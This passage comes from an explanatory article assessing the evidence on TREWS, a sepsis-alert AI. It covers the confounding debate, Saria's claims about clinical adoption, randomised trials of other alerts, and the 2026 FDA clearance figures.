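|---|---|---|
| Lactate test | 73.6% | 64.6% |
| Blood culture | 70.1% | 51.4% |
| Fluids | 55.6% | 47.7% |

The confirmed group had more of all three, as Nemati and colleagues had predicted. The difference in lactate tests was nine percentage points, far smaller than in the coin-flip model. The difference in blood cultures, which doctors order to look for an infection in the blood, was almost 19 points. Across the two groups, 4,324 of the 6,877 patients (63%) had a culture order before TREWS alerted, so in most cases someone was already looking for an infection. In those cases, an alert could still have helped by prompting the team to start antibiotics, but it could not have first raised the suspicion of infection.

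Adams and colleagues then repeated the mortality analysis, also adjusting for these orders and their timing, the time of day, and how many patients and alerts the unit was handling. The mortality gap shrank from 3.3 to 2.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.06 to 4.52. Patients with confirmed alerts still had less organ failure after 72 hours, and their median stay was about nine hours shorter.

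The lactate explanation therefore does not account for the whole result. But an order is a crude sign of what a doctor thinks, because a doctor who is nearly certain of sepsis and one who is running routine tests can place the same order. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure suspicion directly. Adding these rough measures removed about a sixth of the gap, and nobody can say how much of it better measures would remove. A comparison limited to patients with no earlier orders would have helped, but the reply does not include one.

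Settling the question would require comparing similar patients treated with and without TREWS. Nemati and colleagues had no TREWS data, and Adams and colleagues compared only patients who had received an alert. Both sides also had business interests. Saria and Henry stand to earn money from TREWS, while Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded Healcisio, a startup from the University of California San Diego. Mark Sendak, a physician who works on a similar alert at Duke University, told Scientific American he hoped for standardised trials with guidance from outside partners with no stake in the results, such as the FDA.

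## What Saria concludes about deploying AI, and the evidence up to 2026

Saria's conclusions from TREWS are broader than those in the 2022 papers. She set them out in interviews when the papers appeared and again in 2026, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared her company's current version of the system. She founded the company and is its chief executive, so she gains if hospitals accept her conclusions. Studies of other sepsis alerts offer some evidence on whether she is right.

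### An accurate model is only a start

Saria thinks an accurate model is the beginning of the work. According to *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*, NEJM AI's summary of an August 2026 podcast interview, she thinks that for medical AI to reach patients, developers have to test the model on current patients as well as old records, fit it into existing workflows, get physicians to adopt it, monitor it and find a way to pay for it.

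Saria gave her reason for caring about adoption in MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* in May 2026: "If you can't change clinician action, then you're not going to drive outcomes." This is close to true by definition, because an alert can't treat patients itself. But an alert can also fail by changing what clinicians do without helping anyone, for example if they give antibiotics to patients who don't need them.

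Saria wants clinicians to keep making the decisions. In 2022 she told Scientific American that TREWS was "a tool to assist" providers, not to tell them what to do. In Popular Science she compared the alert to a colleague who has read the whole chart and explains the reason for concern. She said she wanted frontline providers to disagree with it, because they can see the patient.

Wanting alerts to change what doctors do conflicts somewhat with wanting doctors to overrule them. The two aims are compatible if doctors mostly disagree when the alert is wrong. The 89% adoption figure doesn't measure whether they do, because it includes dismissals.

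The interview paper supports part of this. Henry and colleagues advise designers to keep augmenting clinicians' judgement instead of replacing it, to maintain adoption and protect against over-reliance.

Saria told Scientific American that the results showed "AI done right actually gets provider adoption". In *Early warnings, few false alerts* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), she said that a platform that works on a problem as hard as sepsis is much easier to extend to other clinical areas. The 2022 papers tested neither claim. All five hospitals got much the same rollout, so nobody could compare AI "done right" with AI done badly. People might also apply "done right" only to systems that clinicians turned out to like.

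Saria told MedCity News that many people mistake FDA clearance for the ceiling when it is "only the floor". She thinks any AI tool that affects patient care should face the same scrutiny, even if it never goes through regulatory review. Many sepsis tools have reached hospitals without FDA review. Her proposal would help patients if the scrutiny caught bad tools, and it would also benefit a company that has already passed it.

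### Whether clinicians elsewhere trust AI for the same reasons

According to MedCity News, Saria says adoption depends on workflow, usability, transparency and measurable improvements in outcomes, among other things. The nearest comparison to TREWS is Sepsis Watch, an alert developed at Duke University that uses deep learning, a type of machine learning whose calculations are especially hard to explain.

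Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed 15 emergency physicians and rapid response nurses who worked with Sepsis Watch. Like the TREWS clinicians, they knew little about machine learning and judged the system by how accurate and useful it had seemed in their own work. Duke used a different workflow, in which nurses read the alerts on a tablet and passed them to physicians. Some of the difficulties came from how staff shared information and from what they didn't know about the model and the process around it.

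These interviews support Saria's emphasis on experience and workflow, but they share some weaknesses with the TREWS interviews. The sample was small, and Mark Sendak, who co-wrote the paper, works on Sepsis Watch.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that clinicians can do without explanations. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed clinicians a sepsis tool with and without SHAP values, which show how far each measurement pushed the tool's estimate up or down. The clinicians strongly preferred the version with the values, and all of them said it improved their understanding. They also scored almost perfectly when asked to interpret it. However, clinicians who prefer a screen in a study may not have time to read it during a shift, which was the obstacle at the TREWS hospital.

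Broader reviews also give explanations more weight than the TREWS clinicians did. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* concludes that adoption depended on whether clinicians found a system trustworthy, interpretable, useful and compatible with their existing work. Clinicians also wanted to keep the authority to decide. A 2024 review, *Barriers to and Facilitators of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Health Care*, reports that some physicians were less inclined to use AI because they knew their patients and valued their own intuition. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites interviews by Hassan and colleagues in which clinical professionals considered explanations essential, particularly when they disagreed with the AI.

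Part of the disagreement arises because people use "explanation" to mean both the list of measurements behind an alert and the calculation that combines them. In *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Smith quotes Kathleen Blake, an adviser at the American Medical Association, who praised the TREWS team for telling users which factors triggered an alert. According to Popular Science, one TREWS user also found it helpful to see the factors but told the researchers, "I don't think my understanding has to go beyond that."

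Trust also doesn't guarantee that a clinician and an AI system will do better together than either alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of such teams. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the team beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

### What happened when other hospitals randomised their alerts

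Unlike the TREWS studies, randomised trials of other alerts compare patients whose clinicians could see an alert with patients whose clinicians could not. These trials better test whether an alert changes treatment and whether it helps patients.

In one such trial, between November 2014 and March 2015, researchers at an academic hospital randomly assigned 1,123 ward patients to usual care with or without a sepsis alert. Within three hours of the alert, doctors had ordered new antibiotics for 35% of the patients in the alert group and 37% of the others, whose alerts stayed silent. Deaths and length of stay did not differ either. Unlike TREWS, the alert used fixed criteria. The trial also covered only general wards, while TREWS got its quickest responses in the emergency department. With so few patients, the researchers could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, but probably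 not a large one.

A machine-learning alert made little difference in a trial by Scott and colleagues. It used two models to predict septic shock, a later and more dangerous stage of sepsis, and sites began displaying it in a random order. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, 39.0% of patients received early treatment with the alert visible and 38.9% without it. The alert had no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics.

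Both results fit Saria's claim that an alert has to change what clinicians do, and they show that displaying a warning is often not enough. PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* describes an emergency department that also sent the warning to pharmacists. A pharmacist reviewed the chart and spoke to the doctor, then sped up blood tests and antibiotics if they suspected sepsis. Patients whose warnings also went to pharmacists got antibiotics sooner. TREWS did not give anyone this job, and a hospital that added it would need to pay for the pharmacist's time.

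The largest of these trials is SCREEN, which covered 60,055 ward admissions at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia from October 2019 to July 2021. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) described the plan in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. The trial used a stepped-wedge design: the software first ran silently on every ward, and then groups of wards switched to visible alerts in a random order until all of them had the alert.

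The SCREEN alert used the qSOFA score and went off when a patient had any two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. TREWS combines many more measurements and lets clinicians ignore its icon, whereas the SCREEN hospitals expected nurses and physicians to acknowledge the alert and document their response, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Physicians in SCREEN acknowledged alerts for 72% of the flagged patients on wards with visible alerts.

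Clinicians on those wards did act differently when the alert was displayed. Critical Care Reviews reports that 14.4% of flagged patients received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% when the alert was silent. Lactate testing rose from 10.3% to 14.2%, and the share who started new antibiotics during their ward stay rose from 72.2% to 80.8%.

The effect on deaths is harder to interpret. On wards with visible alerts, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards with silent alerts, so the raw figures show no benefit. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Wards switched to visible alerts over time, so patients with visible alerts tended to come later in the pandemic, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. If they were sicker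 on arrival, similar death rates could hide a real benefit. But the adjusted result depends on how well the statistical model separated the alert's effect from other changes during those two years.

SCREEN also found signs of harm. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts had 30% higher odds of a new *C. difficile* infection, which antibiotics can bring on, and 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or a similar kidney treatment. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest and similar crises were also more common, but new infections or colonisation with multidrug-resistant bacteria were slightly less common. By changing what clinicians did, the alerts may have saved lives and harmed some patients, so a hospital that measures only deaths, or only faster treatment, could misjudge their overall effect.

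The randomised evidence on sepsis alerts in general is inconclusive. Researchers who pooled seven trials with 3,409 septic patients estimated 16% lower odds of death with an alert, but their confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. In the four trials that reported time to antibiotics, patients received them only about five minutes sooner on average. A 2024 review, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, found a 22% lower risk of death with electronic alerts. This association is encouraging, but the underlying studies varied a good deal, even in the point from which they measured time to treatment.

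None of these trials tested TREWS, and a more accurate alert, or one with a development team on call, might do better. But their results are a reason to be less confident that TREWS will save lives just because doctors respond to it.

### What the FDA cleared

On April 30, 2026, the FDA cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which displays "Sepsis Risk High" in a patient's electronic record. In its summary, the FDA (2026) says the flag "should not be used as the sole basis" for judging whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. This matches Saria's description of a tool that assists clinicians.

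The agency cleared the device as substantially equivalent to the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which was already on the market. The older product gives a single risk score after a doctor has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture. The new one uses 115 types of information and monitors adult patients throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

The company tested it on 7,732 visits to four hospitals. A computer first set aside the visits with no sign of infection and related organ dysfunction. Physicians then reviewed the rest to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. They identified 233 cases.

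| Measure | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% (185 of 233) | Visits with sepsis that got a flag within 24 hours of its onset |
| Specificity | 89.5% (6,715 of 7,499) | Visits without sepsis that got no flag |
| Precision per flag | 11.7% (221 of 1,895) | Flags on patients with sepsis, within 24 hours of its onset |

The company had specified in advance that the lower end of the confidence interval should exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The device missed the sensitivity target, with a lower end of 74.2%, but the FDA still cleared it on the "totality" of its performance. The sensitivity figure also includes flags raised as late as 24 hours after sepsis began, so it does not show how much warning doctors would get.

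The 11.7% measures something different from the 38% of evaluated TREWS alerts that providers confirmed in the tracking study. The 38% reflects providers' opinions and leaves out alerts that nobody answered. The 11.7% covers every flag, including repeated false ones on the same patient. A flag on a patient who has sepsis also counts as false if it falls outside the 24-hour window.

Comparing visits instead of flags is fairer. The device flagged 185 visits with sepsis at the right time and 784 visits without sepsis, so about 19% of these flagged visits involved sepsis. The equivalent figure in the tracking study was about 25%, but the two studies identified sepsis in different ways, so the gap is not good evidence that the newer version is worse. Precision is low in both because sepsis is uncommon. In 100 visits like those in the FDA study, about three patients have sepsis. The device catches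 two or three of them but also flags about ten of the other 97.

The company checked that users could understand the device and carry out the critical tasks, but the FDA review did not test adoption. The FDA summary includes no data on how often clinicians responded during real care or whether patients did better. The plan for monitoring the device after sale is to track its accuracy.

Saria told Healthcare Brew, in *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*, that the clearance validated decades of work proving that a solution works "not just on paper but at the bedside". The summary does not support the claim about the bedside, and her description of clearance as a floor is more accurate.

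Bayesian Health (2026) announced in September that Medicare had approved the device for a New Technology Add-on Payment, which gives hospitals extra money for using certain new technologies. Clearance alone does not provide such funding.

### MemorialCare's results

The most specific recent claims about patients come from MemorialCare, a California hospital group that uses the system. James Leo, chief medical officer of its Physician Society, told MedCity News in May 2026 that adoption in its emergency department had reached 90%. He said mortality was 3.6 percentage points lower when providers engaged with a flag, and that patients got antibiotics in half the time when providers engaged within the first hour.

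In Popular Science in 2022, Fei Wang, a health informatics researcher at Cornell University, questioned whether TREWS would do as well outside the original hospitals, because physicians are hard to persuade to use an unfamiliar tool. The adoption figure partly eases this doubt, since MemorialCare's emergency staff seem to use TREWS even though MemorialCare did not develop it. They also had plenty of help, as the company's team worked with staff from several departments to design workflows that clinicians approved before the launch. Leo did not say what counts as adoption or how quickly providers have to respond.

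The mortality figure is much weaker evidence. It is close to the 3.3 points in the 2022 outcome study, but both figures come from comparing responders with non-responders, and confounding could produce a similar gap at every hospital that buys the system. Leo gave no patient numbers and did not mention any adjustment for how ill the patients were. MemorialCare could learn more by comparing all its septic patients before and after the launch, or by switching on the flag at its hospitals in a random order.
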